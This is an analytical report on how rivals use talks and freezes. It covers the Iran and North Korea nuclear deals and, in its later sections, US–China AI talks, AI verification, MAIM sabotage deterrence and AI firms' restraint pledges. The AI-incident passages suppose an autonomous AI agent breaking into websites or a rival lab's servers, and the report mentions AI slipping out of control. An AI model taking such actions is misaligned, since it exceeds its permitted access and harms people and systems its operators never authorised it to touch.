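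The interim deal of November 2013 between Iran and six world powers was fairly successful at limiting what Iran could gain from delay. According to the text published by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent for six months and to make no further advances at its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow or its unfinished reactor at Arak. It would convert half of its 20 per cent enriched uranium into oxide, a form suited to reactor fuel, and dilute the rest. In return, the six powers released $4.2 billion of Iran's own money from blocked accounts but kept the main oil and banking sanctions.

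The freeze took effect on 20 January 2014. The negotiators extended it to 24 November 2014 and then to 30 June 2015. The IAEA's *Status of Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) confirmed that Iran had not enriched uranium above 5 per cent at any of its declared facilities since the freeze began. By July 2014, inspectors had found that Iran had diluted or converted all 209.1 kilograms of its uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* (2014).

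Iran could therefore gain much less from these talks than from those of 2003, during which it finished the Isfahan plant. Most of the sanctions stayed in force, so delay was also expensive for Iran. The freeze was only one of several reasons the two sides reached a final agreement in July 2015. Iranian voters, for example, had elected Rouhani in 2013 partly because he promised to get the sanctions lifted.

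The freeze still left Iran with what it had already built. In April 2014 the US secretary of state, John Kerry, said that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in about two months. The inspectors' findings covered only declared sites, and even there the parties could dispute what the limits allowed. In November 2014 inspectors reported that Iran had fed uranium gas into a newer type of centrifuge at Natanz. Iran stopped after the Americans objected, but did not accept that it had broken the deal.

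### When the building moves somewhere else

A rival under a freeze can shift its effort to work that the freeze doesn't cover. In the opening example, the freeze prevents 9.6 points of building. If the rival can recover half of that elsewhere, its gain rises from 2.4 to 7.2 and stalling is worthwhile again.

North Korea froze its plutonium program under a 1994 agreement with the United States. It had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, a plant for extracting the plutonium from spent fuel, and two much larger reactors under construction. That spring it unloaded the small reactor's fuel, and the Clinton administration considered bombing the site. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea shut down the small reactor and the extraction plant, stopped building the larger reactors, and left about 8,000 spent fuel rods in storage, all under IAEA monitoring.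 The United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready.

The plutonium freeze held for eight years. North Korea never finished the two large reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and they fell into disrepair. But a bomb can also use enriched uranium, and North Korea began to acquire enrichment equipment, probably in the late 1990s. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in 2006 that A. Q. Khan, who had run Pakistan's enrichment programme, had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges.

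American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 and said afterwards that it had admitted to an enrichment programme, which North Korea denied. The United States and its partners then stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and extracted the plutonium from the stored rods.

Each side accused the other of breaking the agreement. The freeze applied only to the plutonium facilities, but the Framework also committed North Korea to take steps to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both had renounced enrichment. The American complaint therefore had a sound basis. North Korea replied that the Americans had failed to deliver. Oil had often arrived late, many trade sanctions had stayed in place until 2000, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors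 only in August 2002. But North Korea hid its purchases instead of using them to press for faster deliveries, which suggests that it wanted a second route to a bomb and not just a way to complain.

The size of the enrichment programme in 2002 is also uncertain. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only moderate confidence that North Korea was still working towards large-scale enrichment. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. By then it had tested two bombs, probably with plutonium from Yongbyon. The United States lost the freeze on the faster plutonium programme when it halted the oil in response to the hidden enrichment programme.

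### Why deadlines slip

A deadline reduces the rival's gain only if the side that set it will act when the date passes. Call the builder A and the other side B, as before, and suppose B threatens to attack if there is no deal by 30 June. If war is worth 0.50 to B, and B thinks three more months of talks are worth 0.55, it will extend the deadline. A can predict this, so the deadline gives it no reason to hurry.

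B can try to change this by ensuring that it would be worse off if it granted an extension, for instance by publicly promising not to grant one. But B may then have to fight a war it doesn't want, perhaps over talks that were slow for an innocent reason.

The Iran talks show how a freeze weakens deadlines. Because Iran's programme was mostly frozen, the six powers lost little by waiting and twice extended the talks. Without a freeze, each extension would have given Iran more time to build. American legislators tried to discourage further delay with a law of May 2015, which gave Congress 30 days to review an agreement it received by 9 July and 60 days for a later one. The negotiators missed that date too and finished on 14 July.

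The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The same motive would lead a government to extend deadlines. In at least one case, though, Washington did act, if slowly. In July 2014 it publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and five years later, in August 2019, it left the treaty.

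A rival that has watched several deadlines pass may also fail to take the next one seriously, as Iran perhaps did with Trump's 60-day limit in 2025.

### Keeping up with the rival, or slowing it down

B can cancel A's gain from delay by building just as fast, but both sides then pay for the weapons, and B may be too poor or too slow to keep up.

Matching can also help B judge A's intentions, however. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether its rival's aims conflict with its own. If the state adopts limited containment short of war, a hostile rival has less to gain by pretending to cooperate, so cooperative gestures, such as the concessions discussed earlier, become better evidence of good intentions. But a peaceful A may mistake B's precautions for preparations to attack.

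B can also sabotage A's programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. In the earlier model of preventive war, sabotage that held A's later war payoff to 0.60 instead of 0.70 would keep the peace, as long as A made concessions today.

Schram's *When Deterrence Fails* calls such low-level operations "hassling" and finds that being better at them can make the outcome worse. In the model, a growing state, A, doesn't know how good its rival, B, is at hassling, so A doesn't know how fast it can grow before B responds with hassling or war. A's reaction to that uncertainty can cancel the benefit of B's greater ability.

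### Trading in small steps

Two sides that don't trust each other can divide a bargain into steps. Suppose each has to give up something worth 6 to itself and 10 to the other. If they exchange everything at once, a side that cheats saves 6. If they exchange in ten equal steps, it saves only 0.6 on the current step and loses a net gain of 0.4 on each later step. Cheating then loses more than it saves as long as at least two steps remain after the current one.

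When a deal is carried out in steps, a side can still gain by cheating near the end. If both sides expect this, they may stop earlier or never start. Something valuable therefore has to follow the last step, such as trade that a cheater would lose.

The 2013 deal used this method for part of the money. The six powers paid in eight instalments, two of which depended on inspectors confirming that Iran was diluting its uranium on schedule.

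Small steps also take time, which helps a rival that is stalling, and the rival can complete the easy ones and then stop. Alongside the main talks, Iran had agreed to carry out five measures for the IAEA by 25 August 2014. The IAEA (2014) reported that Iran completed one on time and two late, and that by November it had still provided no explanations that would settle the other two, which concerned suspected research on nuclear weapons. The Agreed Framework also put off its most revealing step. North Korea did not have to let inspectors reconstruct its past plutonium production until much of the reactor project was complete, and the project never reached that stage.

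### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections raise the chance of catching a rival that builds in secret. Debs and Monteiro blame preventive war partly on such secrecy, but a government could end it by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom do this because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see targets and weaknesses.

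A deal has to meet two conditions in their model. First, B must be likely enough to catch A cheating. Leaving out discounting, this requires

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that one round of secret building succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that B detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by having a deal, *G* is how much better off A would be with the new weapon than if B caught and punished A, and *k* is the cost of trying.

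Suppose that each attempt by A to build the weapon costs 0.01 and has a one in five chance of raising A's war payoff from 0.35 to 0.70, and that the punishment is a war that destroys 0.15. To deter A, B has to detect at least 25 per cent of attempts. If the weapon would raise A's war payoff to 0.90 instead, B has to detect at least 58 per cent, because A has more reason to cheat.

Unless satellites and spies can achieve this, A must admit inspectors. The second condition is then that B must not prefer to go to war using what the inspectors learn. A could always expel the inspectors and build openly, which is worth 0.41 to it, so a deal can leave B with at most 0.59.

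Without inspections, war is worth 0.50 to B. If the inspectors' reports raise this to 0.55, a deal is still possible, but the inspectors must detect a third of A's attempts to cheat, because B will give A less for complying when war looks more attractive. If the reports raise it to 0.62, no division of the province will satisfy both sides.

If inspections gave away nothing of military value, some deal would always be possible, even over a decisive weapon that A could build quickly. With enough access, B would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never made the deal.

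Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 war. Iraq had a history of hiding weapons programmes, so the United States wanted inspectors to see everything, including Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. That office had hidden Iraq's weapons, but it also protected Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, so he obstructed the inspectors partly for his own safety. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons.

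In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships but never agreed to limit armies or air forces. Spies could easily watch a shipyard, but only inspectors could tell whether a factory was making airliners or bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

Negotiators can sometimes redesign inspections to reveal fewer secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections of its own sites. For the 1987 treaty, the Americans devised a sensor for one missile factory that could show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

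Coe and Vaynman's three groups of cases include arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off did not cause all of that spending, since the rivals also had other reasons to arm. The trade-off's severity is also hard to measure except through what officials said, and an official who dislikes a deal can always object that inspectors might be spies.

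Better inspections can produce less conclusive evidence. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* explains this with a simple model. Suppose a poor system catches half of all cheats, wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest governments, and leaves 40 per cent of governments willing to cheat. An alarm is then correct 87 per cent of the time. A better system catches 90 per cent of cheats, wrongly accuses 2 per cent of honest governments, and deters all but 2 per cent of governments from cheating. Its alarms are correct only 48 per cent of the time, because so few governments cheat. B is safer with the second system but will find it harder to justify punishment.

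### Gaining from a refusal

A weak state may refuse inspections because they would reveal that it has no weapons. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, show that refusing can protect such a state and reduce its need to build weapons.

To adapt their model to A and B, suppose A would lose 100 if B attacked while A was unarmed and 20 if B attacked while A was armed. A weapons programme costs 16 and succeeds four times in five. There is a 10 per cent chance that B will attack whether or not A is armed, a 50 per cent chance that it will never attack, and a 40 per cent chance that it is an opportunist that would attack only if A were unarmed.

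If inspections reveal everything, B attacks an unarmed A half the time and an armed A only 10 per cent of the time. The programme then saves A 38.4 on average, so A always builds. If A refuses inspections, B can't tell whether A is armed, and some opportunists hold back. In equilibrium B attacks 25 per cent of the time, and the programme saves A exactly what it costs, so A can sometimes do without it. If the opportunists range evenly from very cautious to very eager, A builds 78 per cent of the time. Refusing inspections lowers A's average loss from 27.6 to 25.

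B can also benefit, because it is less likely to face an armed rival. But it may mistakenly spare an unarmed state that it wanted to attack, or attack one that turns out to be armed. Baliga and Sjöström find that opportunists may therefore demand inspections, even though the demand encourages A to build. Governments that have already decided whether to attack have no use for the information and prefer not to demand them.

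Baliga and Sjöström also use Saddam as an example. According to a study they cite, he refused to dispel doubts about his weapons because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack. Coe and Vaynman reject the common view that he was trying to deter Iran, citing research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it. This disagreement affects which remedy could have worked. A trustworthy third party that reported only on weapons might have reassured Saddam if he feared what inspectors would learn about his bodyguards. But if he wanted to hide that he had no weapons, even inspectors who disclosed nothing else would have revealed that.

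### Promises that last only while one side is weak

B can also pay A not to build, but A has to believe that the payments will continue. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, considers a case in which an earlier war has left B too exhausted to attack now, but B will recover. Once B can credibly threaten a preventive war, it no longer has to pay. A expects this, so it builds while B is still too weak to attack.

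In the earlier example of such payments, B gave A a share of 0.40 to stop a programme that would cost A 0.10 and raise its war payoff to 0.50. The later period has a weight of 0.8, so future payments are worth 0.32 to A (0.8 × 0.40), while building is worth 0.30 (0.8 × 0.50 − 0.10). A therefore keeps the deal. But if B will recover and then give A only 0.30, keeping the deal is worth 0.24, so A builds. A larger payment today would not help, because A could take it and build anyway.

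Spaniel applies this to the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. The United States was not ready to start another war after the Second World War, but Moscow worried that the Americans might be ready later. This helps explain why Moscow hurried to build the bomb, though Stalin had other reasons to want it and might have built it even if he had expected the Americans to stay weak.

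### Penalties that return by themselves

A rival has less to fear from getting caught if the other side needs a new agreement to punish it. The 2015 deal with Iran tried to solve this with a procedure called snapback. Any participant could complain to the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously violating the deal. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

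The size of the penalty made it poorly suited to small violations. A government that restored all the sanctions over a minor breach would lose the whole deal and have nothing left to threaten. The participants also disagreed about who could use the procedure. When the United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, 13 of the Council's 15 members said it no longer had the right.

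Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Their right to use it would expire on 18 October, so they could not keep waiting as the negotiators of 2014 had done. They offered to extend the date if Iran resumed talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. Iran did not do enough to satisfy them, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions. Iran ended its cooperation with the inspectors, which left the Europeans knowing less about what it was building.

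## Are the United States and China negotiating over AI while racing?

The United States and China are holding talks about AI while racing to develop it, but by late November 2026 neither had accepted any limit on development. They have agreed to discuss risks, to set up a channel for communicating about incidents and, according to the Americans, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

### What the two governments have agreed

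When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes a foreign ministry spokesman on promoting AI and improving its governance. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that a first round had taken place by the time Xi made his return visit to Washington in September.

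Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese government's list of what that visit achieved. The seventh item sets up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November. Nothing on the list limits chips, models or data centres. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the White House announced the same dialogue and channel. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing said only that it respected the American wording.

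Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

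Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, repeated in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day Bessent told an American television interviewer that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

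The agreement is broader than the one Xi reached with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it restricts only how the two countries may use AI, not what they may develop. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

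Trump also said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would require or when the two sides would negotiate them. At the summit he told other leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, but afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulations for safety.

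### Is either side stalling?

A government can stall only if someone has asked it for something. In these texts and speeches, neither country asks the other to stop training larger models, cap its data centres or slow down. Without such a demand, a slow dialogue on incidents isn't evidence that China or the United States is using talks to put off restraint.

Rivals have often managed accidents without limiting what they build. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for American and Soviet warships that came close to each other, and both navies kept building ships. The AI channel could be useful in the same way. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents,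 and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach the two presidents. Neither use of the channel would slow either country's AI development.

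Neither government has publicly offered the other a freeze that both could check, so there has been no acceptance or refusal to interpret.

The charge that China is stalling is more plausible in the dispute over chips, where China has openly demanded that Washington stop tightening its export controls. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who thinks that Beijing is cultivating Trump to stop the controls from escalating. If so, Beijing wants good relations partly to gain time for Chinese chipmakers. They gained little time in November, because Washington announced new controls three days before the presidents met.

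### What they went on building and restricting

The rules of 16 November restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power in overseas data centres without buying the restricted hardware. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China had considerable means to retaliate. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, and China could restrict rare earth exports again.

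Washington still allows some chip sales to China, and the most advanced chip available under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called the company's second tier. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips, but he also gave the usual argument against a complete ban, that China would then make its own.

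Both leaders presented their programmes as good for everyone else. Trump promised to keep pushing for data centres in the United States and to stop American companies from building them abroad. Xi has promoted open-source AI, which other countries can download and adapt, and proposed a shared AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

Bessent said that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He did not treat their lead as something to trade. If he believes what he said, he would see a limit on American development as a limit on defence, even if China accepted the same limit.

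### What each suspects the other of wanting

In May 2025 Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too, and Americans could then be at the mercy of Chinese AI. In September 2026 Trump went further, rejecting any brakes on AI and saying that China wanted to stop American progress, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

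Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicates any cooperation. If he is right, China has little reason to accept limits while it is behind.

The most common Chinese complaint is that the United States wants to keep AI to itself. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A year later, Xi said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had sought the AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the advantage.

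These complaints are about export controls and monopoly, because nobody has proposed a limit on development. The closest precedent comes from nuclear arms control. In July 2020 the United States wanted China to join its nuclear arms talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then China's chief arms control official, replied that China would be happy to take part if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level. He would presumably have the same objection to an AI freeze that left the United States ahead.

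The two sides may also disagree about who would gain from delay. Suppose that the benefits of AI are worth 100 and that each government expects to be able to claim 60 after another year of racing. Unless the race itself would cause them large losses, no division today will satisfy both. At least one government must be wrong, but the talks can fail even if neither is bluffing or stalling.

### What would a pause do to the gap?

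Suppose the follower is 4 months behind and both countries progress at the same pace. If both continue or both pause for 6 months, the gap stays at 4 months. If only the leader pauses for those 6 months, the follower ends up 2 months ahead. Vance was worried about the leader pausing alone, and Fu's objection would apply to both countries pausing.

This arithmetic assumes that the follower would progress just as fast without a leader to learn from. In practice, the follower can read the leader's research, hire its staff and study its products. It can also train its model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, claimed in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies had done this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

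Now suppose the follower makes 0.6 months of progress each month on its own, plus a tenth of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. At a gap of 4 months it gains 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 month per month, so the gap stays the same as long as the leader keeps going. When the leader pauses, the follower has less to copy each month, so its monthly progress falls from 1 month to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and finally 0.6, once it has passed the leader. That adds up to 4.7 months of progress over the 6-month pause, which puts the follower 0.7 months ahead instead of 2. Once the leader resumes at its old pace, it regains first place within two months.

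The size of the gap matters more than the learning. Trump claimed in September that the United States was a year or more ahead. In January 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* that the gap had varied between 4 and 14 months, but its estimate covers only released models. The table therefore also shows a starting gap of 7 months, Epoch AI's average, with the follower's own pace lowered to 0.3 so that the gap is again stable while both continue.

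| What happens for six months | Follower starts 4 months behind | Follower starts 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 4 behind | 7 behind |
| Both pause | 4 behind | 7 behind |
| Leader pauses, follower keeps its full pace | 2 ahead | 1 behind |
| Leader pauses, follower partly depends on it | 0.7 ahead | 2.3 behind |
| Leader stops releasing models but keeps developing them | 5.3 behind | 8.3 behind |

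With a 7-month lead, the United States could pause alone for half a year and still be ahead. But the American government might not want to give up most of its lead, especially if it isn't sure how large that lead is.

The last row should worry the follower because the leader could stop releasing models but secretly keep improving them, which would look much like a real pause from outside. The follower could then learn only from the old models, and the gap would grow.

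The example leaves out chips. A follower short of computing power may be unable to keep up its pace even with full access to the leader's ideas, and the American export controls are intended to have this effect. The example also treats progress as a single number, although a country can be behind in language models and ahead in robots or drones.

### What could each side check?

In an agreement to limit AI, the rules on hardware would be the easiest to verify. Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count chips as they left the factories. Large data centres are also hard to hide. A chip of the kind companies used to train models in 2024 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so a site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts. That is more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Satellite images can show the buildings,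 the cooling equipment and often the power lines.

Even the count of chips would be imperfect. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. China also makes its own chips, so inspectors would need access to its factories as well as to foreign suppliers' records.

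It is harder to know what the chips are being used for. A data centre's electricity bill is weak evidence of whether it is training a new model, answering customers or running experiments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. The paper concluded that states could eventually use these methods to verify rules on large-scale development, but that some of the technology did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested.

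Satellites cannot detect better algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a country that obeyed a fixed limit on computing power could, after 16 months, train a model that would have needed four times as much at the start. To hold capability steady, the two countries would have to tighten the limit regularly and agree on how fast to do so.

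*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), tries to deal with this by also restricting research on more efficient methods. It would ban the largest training runs and monitor any cluster equivalent to more than 16 leading chips of 2022. This low threshold leaves little room for cheating with better algorithms, but it requires monitoring a huge number of sites. The research restrictions would also be hard to enforce, because researchers can work on algorithms with a whiteboard and a few chips.

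Internal use is also hard to monitor, because a company can run thousands of copies of an unreleased model on AI research without any outsider seeing a product. If that work speeds up the next model, it may matter more than anything on sale. Inspectors could detect it only by looking closely at what runs on the chips, which would also put them in a good position to steal the model or choose targets for sabotage. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in older arms control.

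The United States and China could probably verify a rough limit on new data centres sooner than they could verify a pause. The limit would slow both sides only later, because each could keep improving its models on the chips it already has.

### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

If governments cannot verify restraint, they might enforce it with threats. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state would have reason to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival neared AI dominance, because the state would be in danger whether the rival succeeded or lost control of its AI. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

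The sabotage could begin with spying and the covert disruption of training runs. If that failed, a state could move on to overt cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to bombing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation more or less exists already. To make it stable, they want governments to tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection. They also oppose a secret crash programme to build superintelligence first, since China would probably notice and respond.

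In nuclear deterrence, each side threatens to retaliate if the other uses its weapons. MAIM threatens to attack a country for acquiring a capability, so it has more in common with preventive war. Deterrence then depends on whether an attack would be worth its risks. B will carry out the threat only if

*p* × *D* > *k* + *r* × *R*,

where *p* is the chance that sabotage works, *D* the value of the delay it causes, *k* the cost of the operation, *r* the chance that it leads to war and *R* what B would lose in that war.

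Suppose that sabotage has an even chance of delaying A by a year, and that this delay would be worth 0.10 to B. B loses 0.01 by carrying out the operation and runs a 5 per cent risk of a war in which it would lose 0.50. B expects to gain 0.05 and lose 0.035, so its threat is credible. If A keeps copies of its model at other sites and can recover in three months, the delay is worth only a quarter as much. B then expects to gain 0.0125, which is less than the 0.035 it expects to lose, so A can safely ignore the threat.

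Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made a similar objection in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). They doubted that sabotage would set a determined state back far enough. They also thought governments could not see each other's progress clearly and would struggle to say when a rival had gone too far, since AI improves gradually and has no equivalent of a first nuclear test. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focused on the difficulty of observing a rival's progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Western observers with a strong model it had trained cheaply, which suggests that a state counting a rival's chips could miss an important advance.

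Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work with imperfect information and that the alternatives are worse. The first point is true only within limits, since in Debs and Monteiro's theory the threat of attack reliably deters only programmes that the other side can see. MAIM would probably be most useful against a very large, concentrated project that a rival could see and reach. That would give companies and governments a reason to spread their work over many sites and hide it, which would make sabotage and inspection harder.

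### Does faster progress make an attack likelier?

A lead of a given number of months is worth more when progress is faster. If some capability doubles every eight months, a country that is four months ahead has 1.4 times as much of it as its rival. If it doubles every four months, the leader has twice as much, and if it doubles every two months, four times as much.

Diplomacy doesn't speed up to match AI progress. A capability that doubled every eight months would grow about thirteenfold over the two and a half years of the first strategic arms talks. When progress is rapid, capabilities grow more between rounds of talks, which makes it harder for the rising side to keep the peace through concessions and should make preventive attack more tempting.

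Waiting for better evidence, as the observer does in Bas and Coe's model, would also be more dangerous. If the final stage of an AI project took only weeks, a cautious government might act on a weak suspicion for fear of finding out too late.

Several things make the two countries less likely to fight over AI. A country's power does not rise in proportion to its models' test scores, and armies and industries can take years to adopt a new technology. A country only a few months behind may expect to have the same capability before the leader can do much with it. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, so each would probably tolerate a large loss of bargaining power before it fought. This restraint would weaken if AI seemed likely to help one side find and destroy the other's missiles and submarines.

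Faster AI progress probably raises the risk of covert sabotage more than the risk of open war. Nobody has tested this on nuclear-armed rivals like the United States and China. The best-known attacks on a weapons programme, Stuxnet and the 2025 bombing, were both against Iran, which could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Cyber sabotage might also look much like an accident. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese laboratory's servers by mistake, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. A message through the new channel explaining the mistake could help, but a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Sharing logs that Chinese engineers could check against their own would be more convincing, but the logs might reveal how the agent worked. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how the two governments protect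 such sensitive information.

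## Do AI companies' calls for restraint bind them while they build?

An AI company that fears a rival's growth cannot start a preventive war. It can release its next model sooner, hire the rival's researchers, lobby for rules that would hurt the rival more, or go to court, as Elon Musk did in 2024 when he sued OpenAI, which he had helped found. None of these is likely to stop a well-funded competitor, so a company that uses talk of restraint to gain time risks much less than Russia did in 1903. Its rivals will probably respond by speeding up their own development.

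Unlike states, companies also have a government above them that could enforce a deal. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that this effectively took them off the market while Anthropic improved their security. The government could presumably also punish a company for breaking an agreement to slow down, but President Trump has rejected any such restraints. Competition law may even forbid such an agreement, since part of the law's purpose is to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

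So far the companies have mostly made statements. How far a statement binds a company depends on what the company gives up, whether the statement applies only if others act too, whether outsiders can check that the company is following it, and what happens if the company doesn't.

| Statement | Cost to the speaker | Depends on others? | Can outsiders check it? | If the speaker breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
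| Musk's signature on the pause letter, March 2023 | None at the time | Yes, on every laboratory | No system existed | Nothing |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, February 2026 | Small unless it has a clear lead | Yes, on rivals' progress | Partly, from its risk reports | Anthropic can rewrite the policy |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Almost none | Yes, on governments | It contains no promise to check | Nothing |
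| Promise to admit outside evaluators, September 2026 | Risk of exposing secrets | No | Partly | Evaluators could complain publicly |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Audits and staff | No | Partly, through auditors | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | At least six weeks on one model | No | Hardly | Investors might sue |

### Promises with a way out

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it. He had incorporated his AI company, xAI, on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter's date, and announced it in July. xAI had no model yet and could hardly have overtaken GPT-4 in six months, so the pause would have held back his rivals while he hired staff and bought chips. This does not prove that was his motive, because he had been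 warning about AI for years. No major laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed, according to a 2026 Inc. Russia article.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have such a lead, and it decides for itself whether it does.

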